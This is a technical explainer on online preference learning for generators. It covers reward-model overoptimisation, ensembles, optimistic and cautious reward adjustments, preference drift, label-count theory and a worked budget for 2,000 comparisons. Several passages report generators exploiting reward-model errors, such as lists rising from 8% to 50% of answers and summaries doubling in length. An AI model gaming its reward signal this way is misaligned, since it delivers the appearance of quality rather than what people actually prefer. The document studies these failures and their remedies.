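The last check is to track what the generator produces. A program can measure the average distance between outputs' feature vectors, the share of near-duplicates, and simple properties such as length, list formatting or the presence of animals. This needs no labels and can expose errors that an ensemble misses. In one experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data contained lists. After training against an ensemble, about 50% of the model's answers did.

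But a change in the outputs can be intended. The illustrator wants fewer glossy pictures, so some loss of variety is a success. Measuring diversity also doesn't reveal whether the reward underrates outputs that were always rare.

When a property becomes much more common, a few targeted comparisons can show whether people want it. In the invented run, the studio could show people 20 pairs of equally loose pictures, with an animal in only one picture of each pair. Suppose the reward model predicts that the animal picture will win 88% of the time, and the studio accepts this prediction only if the animal picture wins at least 14 of the 20 comparisons. If people actually have no preference, the studio will wrongly accept the prediction about 6% of the time. If the prediction is correct, the studio will wrongly reject it less than 1% of the time. Testing a specific suspicion like this takes far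 fewer labels than measuring a small change in the overall win rate.

### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment is also the most direct test of whether repeated rounds correct reward errors. It used the public AlpacaFarm reward model as the simulated rater, and the learned reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. Each round added 1,000 labels and trained the generator for 6,000 steps. The researchers ran nearly every set-up with eight random seeds and measured the true reward on 2,000 held-out instructions.

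They varied three choices.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the new reward model | latest round only, all rounds, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | all rounds worked best |
| Reward for training the generator | latest reward model, average of all rounds' models, lowest of their scores, or one model with averaged weights | no clear gain over the latest model at 70 million parameters |
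| Generator's starting point | reference model, previous generator, or a point partway between | the reference model was most robust |

Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds. With the best combination, which used all the labels and restarted from the reference model, the learned and true rewards moved closer together each round. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the generator's KL divergence from the reference model passed about 200. By the fourth, the true reward stayed above zero at that divergence in runs that restarted from the reference model, whichever labels they used. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and a small gap between learned and true reward remained after the fourth.

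Using all the labels helped most at divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round, this option trained the reward model on 4,000 labels and the others trained it on 1,000, so much of its advantage probably came from having more data. But every option required 4,000 labels by then, so discarding three-quarters of them saved only training time. Averaging reward models or taking their lowest score worked much better with 160 million parameters, and by the fourth round performed almost as well as using all the labels.

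Restarting from the reference model is the least flexible choice because the generator must relearn its earlier improvements every round, which limits its progress. Wolf and colleagues suggest that starting partway might catch up after more rounds, especially with a larger reward model. One run of four rounds took about 35 hours on a single Nvidia A100, plus 18 hours to score its outputs with the simulated rater.

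They also describe a possible end point, in which the developer trains a generator against a reward model, refits the reward model on the new outputs and gets the same reward model back. The reward model could still be wrong, because the new outputs might not include the brush drawings it underrates.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What it corrects | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the reward model from scratch on all labels | the influence of early labels on its weights | training time that grows each round |
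| Restart the generator | the influence of earlier rewards on its weights | a full training run each round |
| Reserve labels for later rounds | errors that appear only on the improved generator's outputs | a less accurate first reward model |
| Stop early | exploitation of the current reward model's errors | any real improvement that further training would bring |
| Average several reward models | errors that differ between the models | training and running every model |

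In the invented run, the studio should first stop training and return to the third checkpoint. It can then collect targeted comparisons about animals, refit the reward model on all the labels and restart the generator. Restarting the generator before refitting the reward model would waste a training run, because the same reward model would lead the new generator to the same animals. The studio will still miss outputs that the reward model underrates unless some of the new comparisons include them.

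The illustrator can refit in seconds, since she is fitting only a linear last layer to 600 comparisons. Restarting her generator takes more computing time but no new clicks. She could reserve labels by splitting her 600 clicks into three sittings of 200. Wolf and colleagues also used equal batches but did not compare them with other ways of dividing the labels.

### How much an ensemble helps

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models as a remedy for reward errors. On a summarisation task, they generated many summaries and picked the one with the highest average score across the ensemble. Summaries picked by a single reward model beat the original generator's 85.3% of the time on average. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a base model and 90% for one whose members had different base models. The more diverse ensemble is expensive because it requires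 pretraining five base models.

Neither kind of ensemble removed errors that all its members shared. Besides the rise in lists, summaries became twice as long when the generator trained on human preferences. When it trained for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. They suspect that epistemic neural networks, which DeepMind used to choose its queries, have the same weakness.

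Afrin and Shihab give a formula for how much correlated errors reduce the benefit. If J members have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging

J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent members would. With a correlation of 0.5, five members are worth 1.7 independent ones and 100 are worth 1.98. No number of members can be worth more than two. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves how fast the average improves when members come from different training runs, but an error that every run repeats would stay in the average.

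Searching over more candidates also exploits more of the remaining error. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, the limit on how much the ensemble can overrate its chosen output grows with √(log K), where K is the number of candidates. Going from 16 candidates to 1,000 raises this limit by 58%.

Ensembles that use less compute share most of one network. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes earlier work in which members that each had a small set of added weights throughout the network resisted overoptimisation better than members that differed only in a linear last layer. A developer without the compute for separate base models may therefore benefit more from small changes throughout the network than from extra last layers.

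### Optimism for queries, caution for release

An exploration bonus raises the reward of uncertain outputs, while a cautious developer lowers it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both adjustments from closely related formulas. If the reward of an output has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the adjusted reward is

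μ + σ²/(2β) for optimism, and μ − σ²/(2β) for caution

where β is the KL weight. The optimistic version averages exp(r/β), the factor by which training multiplies an output's probability, over the possible rewards. The cautious version assumes an adversary who can make the rewards worse but pays a KL penalty for departing from the estimated distribution.

With β = 0.5, the adjustment is σ². Suppose the reward model scores an ordinary loose picture at 1 ± 0.2 and a brush drawing at 0.5 ± 1. Adding the adjustment gives optimistic rewards of 1.04 and 1.5, so the program should show the illustrator the brush drawing. Subtracting it gives cautious rewards of 0.96 and −0.5, so a generator released today should favour the loose picture. If her next clicks change the brush drawing's estimate to 1.6 ± 0.5, its cautious reward rises to 1.35, and the released generator should then favour the brush drawing.

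The two rules don't conflict, because further labels can correct an overrated output during the run but not after release. A developer can therefore train with the bonus while collecting labels, then restart from the reference model and train the final version on the cautious reward. This requires one extra training run and new comparisons of the final version's outputs, which nobody has judged yet.

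The adjustment is only as reliable as the estimate of σ. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five ensemble members has a relative error of about 71%. By the same formula, 100 members would reduce this to 14%. Neither estimate would include an error that all the members share. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, averaging the members' scores was usually the best method or close to it. Subtracting the standard deviation gave similar results, and taking the lowest score did worse. Making the members more diverse mattered more in these experiments than combining their scores cautiously.

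Caution at the start of a run may do harm. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training can make a model exploit reward errors more when it later learns online.

### When the person has changed their mind

A reward model can also become wrong because the person's taste changes. Suppose the illustrator used to like blank paper but now thinks it looks unfinished. Her new choices will contradict the reward model's predictions, just as they would if the model had been wrong about her taste from the start.

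Repeating old comparisons can show whether a user's taste has changed or the reward model is wrong. If she misclicks one time in ten, her two answers to the same clear-cut pair will differ 18% of the time. She should then reverse about five of 30 repeated pairs, so 12 reversals would be strong evidence that her taste has changed. The pairs need to be clear-cut because she might reverse a near-tie even if her taste hasn't changed. If she repeats her old choices but the reward model still mispredicts new ones, the reward model is wrong.

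*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) studies how to adapt when only some preferences change. It trains a small network to choose among four existing answers from language models, rather than fine-tuning a generator. The network learns from a numerical rating of the answer it chose. The ratings come from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. To simulate drift, the researchers inverted all the ratings from between 25% and 75% of users.

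PEARL's network represents each user and answer as a list of features and records how much evidence it has for each direction in feature space. When a prediction error is larger than that user's recent average, PEARL raises the uncertainty only along the features of that answer. It also explores more for users whose ratings it has recently predicted badly.

The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes over the same interactions with half the users inverted.

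| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| PEARL without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| Always choose the highest predicted rating | 0.601 |
| Use only a recent window of data | 0.544 to 0.560 |
| Never update | 0.541 |
| Choose at random | 0.542 |

When the preferences of 75% of users were inverted, the model that never updated scored 0.480, worse than random choice. When preferences stayed the same, PEARL had no advantage over always choosing the answer with the highest predicted rating (0.681 against 0.684). Under drift, PEARL chose better answers than that method, but checking calibration alone would not have shown this, because both methods accurately predicted the ratings of the answers they chose.

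These results support keeping old data when only part of it is out of date, but they don't show that PEARL saves labels. It had no significant lead after a single pass in which half the users had their tastes reversed. The simulation also reversed a user's whole taste, whereas the illustrator has changed her mind about only one quality. In a test with gradual drift, selective forgetting added just 0.002. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy leave binary feedback, such as clicks, to future work.

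Which labels to discard depends on what the repeated comparisons show. These rules are an inference from the evidence above.

- If the reward model is wrong but her choices are consistent, keep every label. Add comparisons where the predictions fail, then discard the old reward model's weights and refit.
- If she has changed her mind about blank paper only, discard old comparisons between pictures that differ noticeably in blank paper. Keep the others, which still show what she thinks of line and colour.
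- If she reverses choices of every kind, discard all labels from before the change. Repeating a few pairs from each round helps to date it.

If 300 old comparisons show that she liked blank paper and she now dislikes it equally strongly, keeping them means she needs another 300 similar comparisons just to bring its estimated weight back to zero. But if her taste has not changed, cutting 300 valid labels to the latest 50 makes the standard errors about 2.4 times as large.

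## Estimating how many comparisons are needed

Published experiments have used from a few hundred to 200,000 labels, and some theorems require far more. These numbers are often counts of different things and are tied to different measures of success, so a developer can't rely on a number from one paper to decide how many labels to collect.

### What the number counts

A human label takes a person's time, while a simulated label takes only computation. A numerical score can carry several times as much information as a comparison. Most generated samples never reach a rater. In the DeepMind experiment, the generator wrote about 32 answers for every label. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) therefore counts labels and generated samples separately, and an algorithm can use few of one but many of the other.

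The estimate also depends on how success is defined. Regret adds up the value lost in every round, which suits a service whose users see each output during training. The illustrator doesn't publish the pictures she clicks on, so she cares only about the final generator and would accept 100 ugly pictures if they improved the reward model.

Low regret during training guarantees a good generator at the end. If the total regret after T comparisons is R(T), a generator picked at random from the run has an average regret of R(T)/T. This average falls to 0.01 after about 650 comparisons when R(T) is log T, and after 10,000 when R(T) is √T. But a run with high regret can also end with an excellent generator, so a regret bound may overstate how many comparisons the illustrator needs.

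### Why a loop without a bonus can work

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study a loop in which each round compares one output from the current generator with one from the reference model. The algorithm then refits the reward model to all the choices so far and moves the generator to the exact KL-penalised optimum for the new rewards. They call this greedy because it uses the estimated rewards as they are, with no exploration bonus. They prove that its total regret over T rounds grows only as log T.

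1. The penalty keeps every output in play. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL-penalised solution can multiply or divide an output's reference probability by at most exp(1/β). With β = 0.5, every output keeps at least 13.5% of its original probability, however badly the reward model underrates it. The generator's own randomness therefore does some of the exploring.
2. Small reward errors cost very little. The value lost is at most 1/β times the average squared error of the reward model, so halving the error cuts this limit to a quarter. Without a penalty, the generator would always produce the top-scoring output, and the loss could be as large as the error itself.
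3. The losses add up slowly. After t comparisons, the squared error is roughly proportional to 1/t, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T is about log T. If the loss were proportional to the error, the terms would be 1/√t and the total would grow as √T.

The result also covers general preference models, which can represent cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. According to Wu and colleagues, the best earlier guarantee for these models implied regret of order √T, and its algorithm needed an explicit form of optimism.

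### The constant in front of the logarithm

The proof contains a hidden factor of exp(1/β). The squared error that matters is the error on outputs the generator might produce, but half of the labelled outputs come from the reference model. The proof multiplies by this factor to convert error on the labelled outputs into error on the generator's outputs. If rewards span a range R instead of 1, the same argument about probabilities gives exp(R/β).

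The factor exp(R/β) is 7.4 when R/β is 2, about 400 when it is 6, and about 22,000 when it is 10. Suppose the regret bound were exactly exp(R/β) × log T, measured in units of the reward range. Each round can lose at most 1, so the bound is useful only once it drops below T. Although the bound grows only logarithmically in T, this takes about 23 comparisons when R/β is 2, 3,300 when it is 6, and 276,000 when it is 10.

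The paper's offline theorem gives explicit constants. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with labels collected on the reference model's own outputs, it requires

6/β × exp(2/β + 1) × log(N/δ) / ε

comparisons, where N is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the accepted risk of failure and ε is the accepted loss. With 1,000 candidates, a 5% risk and a loss of 0.1, this is about 12,000 comparisons at β = 1 and 176,000 at β = 0.5. These are sufficient numbers, and real problems may need far fewer, but they show why nobody should set a budget from the theorem.

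Wu and colleagues also ran a simulation with six possible outputs and β = 1. The greedy loop had slightly higher regret than versions with a bonus, and all the curves had a similar shape. At that setting every output keeps at least 37% of its reference probability, so a long wait was very unlikely in this test. The researchers leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary.

### Learning only which output is best

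Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that the usual regret is stricter than many applications need because it measures whether the generator gives the right probability to every output. Kang instead measures the reward lost by always choosing the output that the learned reward model ranks first, and calls this temperature-zero regret.

By this measure, total regret in the greedy online loop stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. With offline labels from the reference model, the expected loss falls exponentially, so the number of comparisons needed grows only as log(1/ε). This is because slightly wrong scores can still rank the outputs correctly. Once the score errors are smaller than half the gap between the best output and the next one, the top choice is correct and the loss is zero.

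The proof assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, that the set of candidates is compact (a technical limit on its size), and that under every candidate the best output beats every other by some minimum margin. The last condition often fails for language models, because they can usually produce a near-copy of the best answer with almost the same reward. The measure also assumes that a program can find the top-ranked output among everything the reference model might write, but in practice it can only search a sample.

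The constants are again large. Suppose rewards lie within 1 of their average, and any reward function that picks a wrong output fits the choices worse by at least 0.1 on the training loss. Every additional 93,000 comparisons then reduce the offline bound by a factor of 2.7. The same reduction in the online bound takes exp(8/β) times as many comparisons, or about 3,000 times as many at β = 1.

In simulation, the loop learned much faster than these bounds suggest. Kang again used six outputs and ran 200 rounds, and the loss was close to zero well before round 100. With offline labels, an exponential curve fitted the decline in loss better than an inverse one over the first 1,000 comparisons. But Kang had tried candidate problems until the 47th gave a clear winner in every context, and the fitted reward functions did not all satisfy the margin condition. The result shows how quickly the loop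 can learn when a problem is small and has clear winners, which is also why a few hundred clicks may be enough to choose between a few styles.

### Why the opponent matters

The exponential factor also arises because lopsided pairs provide little information. Suppose the illustrator has two good pictures with rewards of 5 and 7, and the program compares each with a poor picture whose reward is 0. The good pictures win 99.3% and 99.9% of the time, and telling these rates apart at two standard errors takes about 900 comparisons for each picture. If the program compares the two good pictures directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, and fewer than ten comparisons are usually enough to identify it.

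Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, use this observation to build an algorithm called SE-POPO. In each stage, the current generator competes against a fixed opponent, and the program adds a bonus for reward functions under which the generator would beat that opponent more often. The improved generator becomes the opponent for the next stage. Even against a weak opponent, the generator can improve by a roughly constant amount per stage, so the number of stages needs to grow only in proportion to the reward range.

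The number of comparisons needed provably grows as d × R⁷/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. This bound is polynomial in R, whereas earlier bounds were exponential. However, if the earlier factor was exp(R), R⁷ is smaller only once R exceeds about 21, and if it was exp(2R), only once R exceeds about 6.6. At a reward gap of 6.6, the worse output wins about once in 700 comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. Real people misclick more often than that, so the theoretical advantage may not carry over to human labels.

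SE-POPO's theorem is consistent with the logarithmic one because Chen and colleagues let the KL penalty shrink as the run gets longer. They compare the generator with the best one under no penalty. If β were 1/√T, the factor exp(1/β) in Wu and colleagues' guarantee would already be about 22,000 at 100 comparisons, making the guarantee useless.

The experiments used Llama-3-8B, with another reward model as the simulated rater. After three iterations, SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts, against 72.4% for online DPO and 73.0% for XPO, an earlier method that adds a bonus to DPO. On AlpacaEval, the length-corrected win rates were 40.1% for SE-POPO, 36.1% for online DPO and 38.2% for XPO. The researchers left out half of the bonus because it required slow generation during training, and they note that the remaining half encourages longer answers.

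The SE-POPO experiments did not measure label savings, but the win rates allow a rough estimate. SE-POPO had reached 68.2% after two iterations. If its win rate rose linearly during the third, it passed online DPO's final score about four-fifths of the way through that iteration. With the same number of labels in each iteration, that is a saving of about 6% of all the labels.

### Bonuses for rare and unfamiliar answers

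Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that a common kind of exploration bonus has no effect in its exact form. The bonus favours reward functions that would let the best KL-penalised generator score highly. But adding the same amount to every answer's reward raises that score without changing the predicted choices or the generator. Earlier methods worked in practice because their code used approximations that removed this problem.

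Their replacement makes the generator less likely to produce answers that the reference model writes often, and more likely to produce others. It needs no extra samples, but it uses rarity as a substitute for uncertainty. A rare answer may be in a style that raters have already judged many times, and a common answer may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed.

With Llama-3-8B and a simulated rater, models trained with three versions of the bonus won between 74.3% and 75.0% of comparisons with the starting model, against 73.1% for the same method without a bonus. The gain was larger on hard maths problems. From a set of 17,000 problems, Li and colleagues removed about 5,000 that the starting model could solve within two attempts. After training on the rest, the average share of test problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 56.9% to as much as 62.8%. A program checked the answers,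 so the labels did not depend on taste. The larger gain fits the theory that exploration should help most when good outputs are rare.

*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces COPO, a method that rewards answers unlike those already collected. It gives each answer a bonus of about 1/√N, where N is the number of times the program has seen similar answers. Exact answers almost never repeat, so a small network estimates N. Each time an answer appears, the program labels it with a random list of +1s and −1s, and the network learns to predict the average list. The squared entries of that average list have a mean of 1 after one appearance and about 0.01 after 100, because the random signs mostly cancel. The bonus is the square root of this mean, or about 0.1 after 100 appearances.

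An idealised version of COPO with linear rewards has a proven regret of order √T. In the experiment, a small reward model ranked three answers to each prompt, two of them from an existing dataset of 60,000 examples. COPO's best length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 27.2% with Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, against 22.2% for online DPO. With Llama-3-8B it was 35.5% against 33.9%.

Exploration can't explain most of this gain. In each iteration, the program collects answers before applying the bonus, so the bonus can't affect the first batch of labels. Yet with Zephyr, COPO led online DPO by 5.9 points after the first iteration and by 4.7 after the third. With Llama-3-8B, the lead fell from 2.8 points to 2.4. The bonus probably helped by changing how the generator learned from the same data. SE-POPO's results look more like exploration, because its lead on held-out prompts grew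 from 0.1 points after the first iteration to 1.7 after the second.

### What the reference model must already contain

No bonus can make a rare output easy to generate. Foster and colleagues measure this difficulty with the coverage coefficient, C, which is the largest factor by which the best generator multiplies any output's reference probability. C is 72 for the brush drawing, which the best generator would raise from 1% to 72% of the output.

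According to an earlier result, online DPO, which explores only through the generator's own randomness, can need at least the smaller of C and exp(R/β) labels, up to a constant. An algorithm with a suitable exploration bonus avoids this requirement. The number of labels it needs depends on the number of features and the accepted error, and can be small even when C is huge, so coverage does not set a strict minimum on how many labels people must provide.

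But it does affect how much computation is needed. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that finds good outputs by sampling can need to generate at least the smaller of C and exp(R/β) samples. If the illustrator's ideal picture appears once in 10,000 attempts, the program will have to draw about 10,000 pictures on average to find one, though she doesn't have to look at them all.

Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, generates many candidates from the reference model and picks those that cover the space of features, which reduces the number of labels needed but takes more computation. They also prove that methods which explore only with trained generators of the standard form cannot always keep both labels and computation low, even when coverage is good. The results assume that the features are known, that rewards are linear in them, and that raters give numerical scores, though the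 algorithm extends to comparisons.

### When greedy loops succeed and fail

Much of the disagreement between theory and experiment arises because "greedy" refers to different algorithms. Wu and colleagues keep a fixed penalty for departing from the reference model and compare the generator's outputs with that model's. Kang keeps the penalty but draws both outputs from the current generator. In the diffusion experiments with SEIKO, the greedy loop omitted the bonus, the previous-round penalty and possibly the reference penalty. Without a reference penalty, the probability of an underrated output can fall below any fixed share of its original value, so the proof fails at its first step.

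The guarantees also assume an exact solution, and a trained network can let a rare output's probability fall below the theoretical minimum.

The choice of opponent involves a trade-off. Comparing the generator's outputs with the reference model's continues to provide evidence about everything the reference model can produce, but the pairs become more lopsided as the generator improves. Chen and colleagues tested this with online DPO. After three iterations, the generator beat the starting model 91.2% of the time when both outputs in each pair came from the current generator, and 89.4% when one came from the starting model. For a small project with a wide reward range, this favours opponents close in quality to the current generator, plus some pairs from the reference model to catch underrated outputs.

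### Reported budgets

The table lists the label counts from experiments on several kinds of generator and on Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot. Where the researchers compared a method with a baseline at a similar result, the saving is the baseline's label count divided by the method's.

| Work and task | Label | Rater | Labels used | Baseline | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robot backflip | comparison | people | 900 | none | not measured |
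| Ziegler and colleagues, writing styles | best of four | people | 5,000 | offline, same number | none (win rates of 50% and 52%) |
| HERO, distorted body parts in images | good/bad, plus a favourite | people | about 1,250, implied | D3PO, 5,000 | 4 times |
| Asghari and colleagues, general prompts | comparison | simulated | under 20,000 | offline, 200,000 | over 10 times |
| Melikidze and colleagues, DPO on varied answers | comparison | simulated | 5,000–10,000 | random pairs, 60,000 | at least 6 to 12 times |
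| SEIKO, image aesthetics | score | simulated | 15,360 | one round, same number | not measured (8.17 against 7.22) |
| Flow-Direct, image aesthetics | score | simulated | about 280 | DSearch, 1,600 | 5.8 times |
| Chen and colleagues, general prompts | comparison | simulated | three iterations | online DPO, same number | not measured (about 6% by interpolation) |
| Bai and colleagues, general prompts | ranking of three | simulated | up to 60,000 | online DPO, same prompts | not measured |

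The savings in these rows can't be ranked fairly because the baselines differ in strength. An offline run that never uses samples from an improved generator is easier to beat than online DPO. Scoring an output also takes a different amount of work from comparing two, and most counts leave out the labels used for tuning. Only HERO measured its saving with human raters.

The saving in labels also depends on the quality level at which researchers measure it. Suppose one method's remaining loss falls as 1/√n and another's as 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of labels. The slower method needs 100 labels to match the faster one's loss at 10 labels, and 10,000 to match its loss at 100, so the saving grows from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100. Google DeepMind's projected thousandfold gain comes from extending two curves in this way.

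### Budgeting 2,000 comparisons

A developer can learn more from a small pilot than from any row in the table. Suppose a studio wants an image generator to draw in its house style and can pay for 2,000 comparisons. At 30 seconds each, they take about 17 hours. One reasonable division, with figures invented for the example, is

| Use | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Pilot on the reference model's pictures | 200 |
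| Three training rounds of 400 | 1,200 |
| Four audits of 100 | 400 |
| Reserve for correcting errors | 200 |

In the pilot, the studio compares 200 random pairs of pictures from the reference model, using prompts typical of its real work. It times the comparisons and asks staff to mark any picture they would publish.

To estimate coverage, staff mark 8 of the 400 pictures as publishable, or 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9% to 3.9%. If the studio wants 70% of the final output to be publishable, training must raise the share 35-fold, so the coverage coefficient is at least 35. At 2%, about 16 of the next 400 random pairs would contain a publishable picture, which is enough to start learning from.

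If staff had marked none, the true share could be anywhere from zero to 0.75%. In that case, the studio should improve the prompts or train on a few example drawings before collecting more comparisons. It could also generate thousands of pictures and show people a varied selection.

The studio can begin with a stronger penalty, β = 1 rather than 0.5, and relax it once an audit has confirmed the scores. The pilot contains too few good pictures to measure the reward range, so the studio assumes a range of 3. Under that assumption, a reward model that badly underrates the publishable pictures could in theory cut their share from 2% to 0.005% at β = 0.5, but no lower than 0.1% at β = 1.

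To fit a learning curve, the studio trains on the 200 pilot labels, then adds two rounds of 400. After each stage, it uses 100 audit comparisons to measure how often people prefer the new generator to the reference model. The win rate is 58% after 200 training labels, 66% after 600 and 70% after 1,000.

A straight line fitted to these figures against the logarithm of the label count rises by about 5 points each time the number of labels doubles. It predicts 72% after the third round, with a 95% interval of about ±10 points if the trend is in fact linear on this scale. The last 400 labels would therefore add about 2.5 points and take more than three hours to collect.

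The same line reaches 80% at about 3,900 training labels. But each audit has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and changing the slope by one standard error in either direction moves the estimate to 1,900 or 50,000 labels. The studio can conclude that 80% is unlikely within its budget, but not how much more money it would need. Using the same prompts in every audit would reduce some of the noise.

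The 200 reserve labels are best kept until there is an error to fix. Using them for ordinary training would add only about one point, according to the fitted line. They are worth more if the audits find a specific mistake, such as a preference for pictures with animals, because the studio can then collect the pairs that would correct it. If the problem is coverage, the studio can use them on unusual pictures from the reference model.

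The studio must run the last 100 audit comparisons after any such correction, on the version it plans to release. If people prefer that version 64 times out of 100, that is still compatible with the predicted 72%. If they prefer it only 50 times, the studio should return to the last version that passed its audit, even though the budget is gone.
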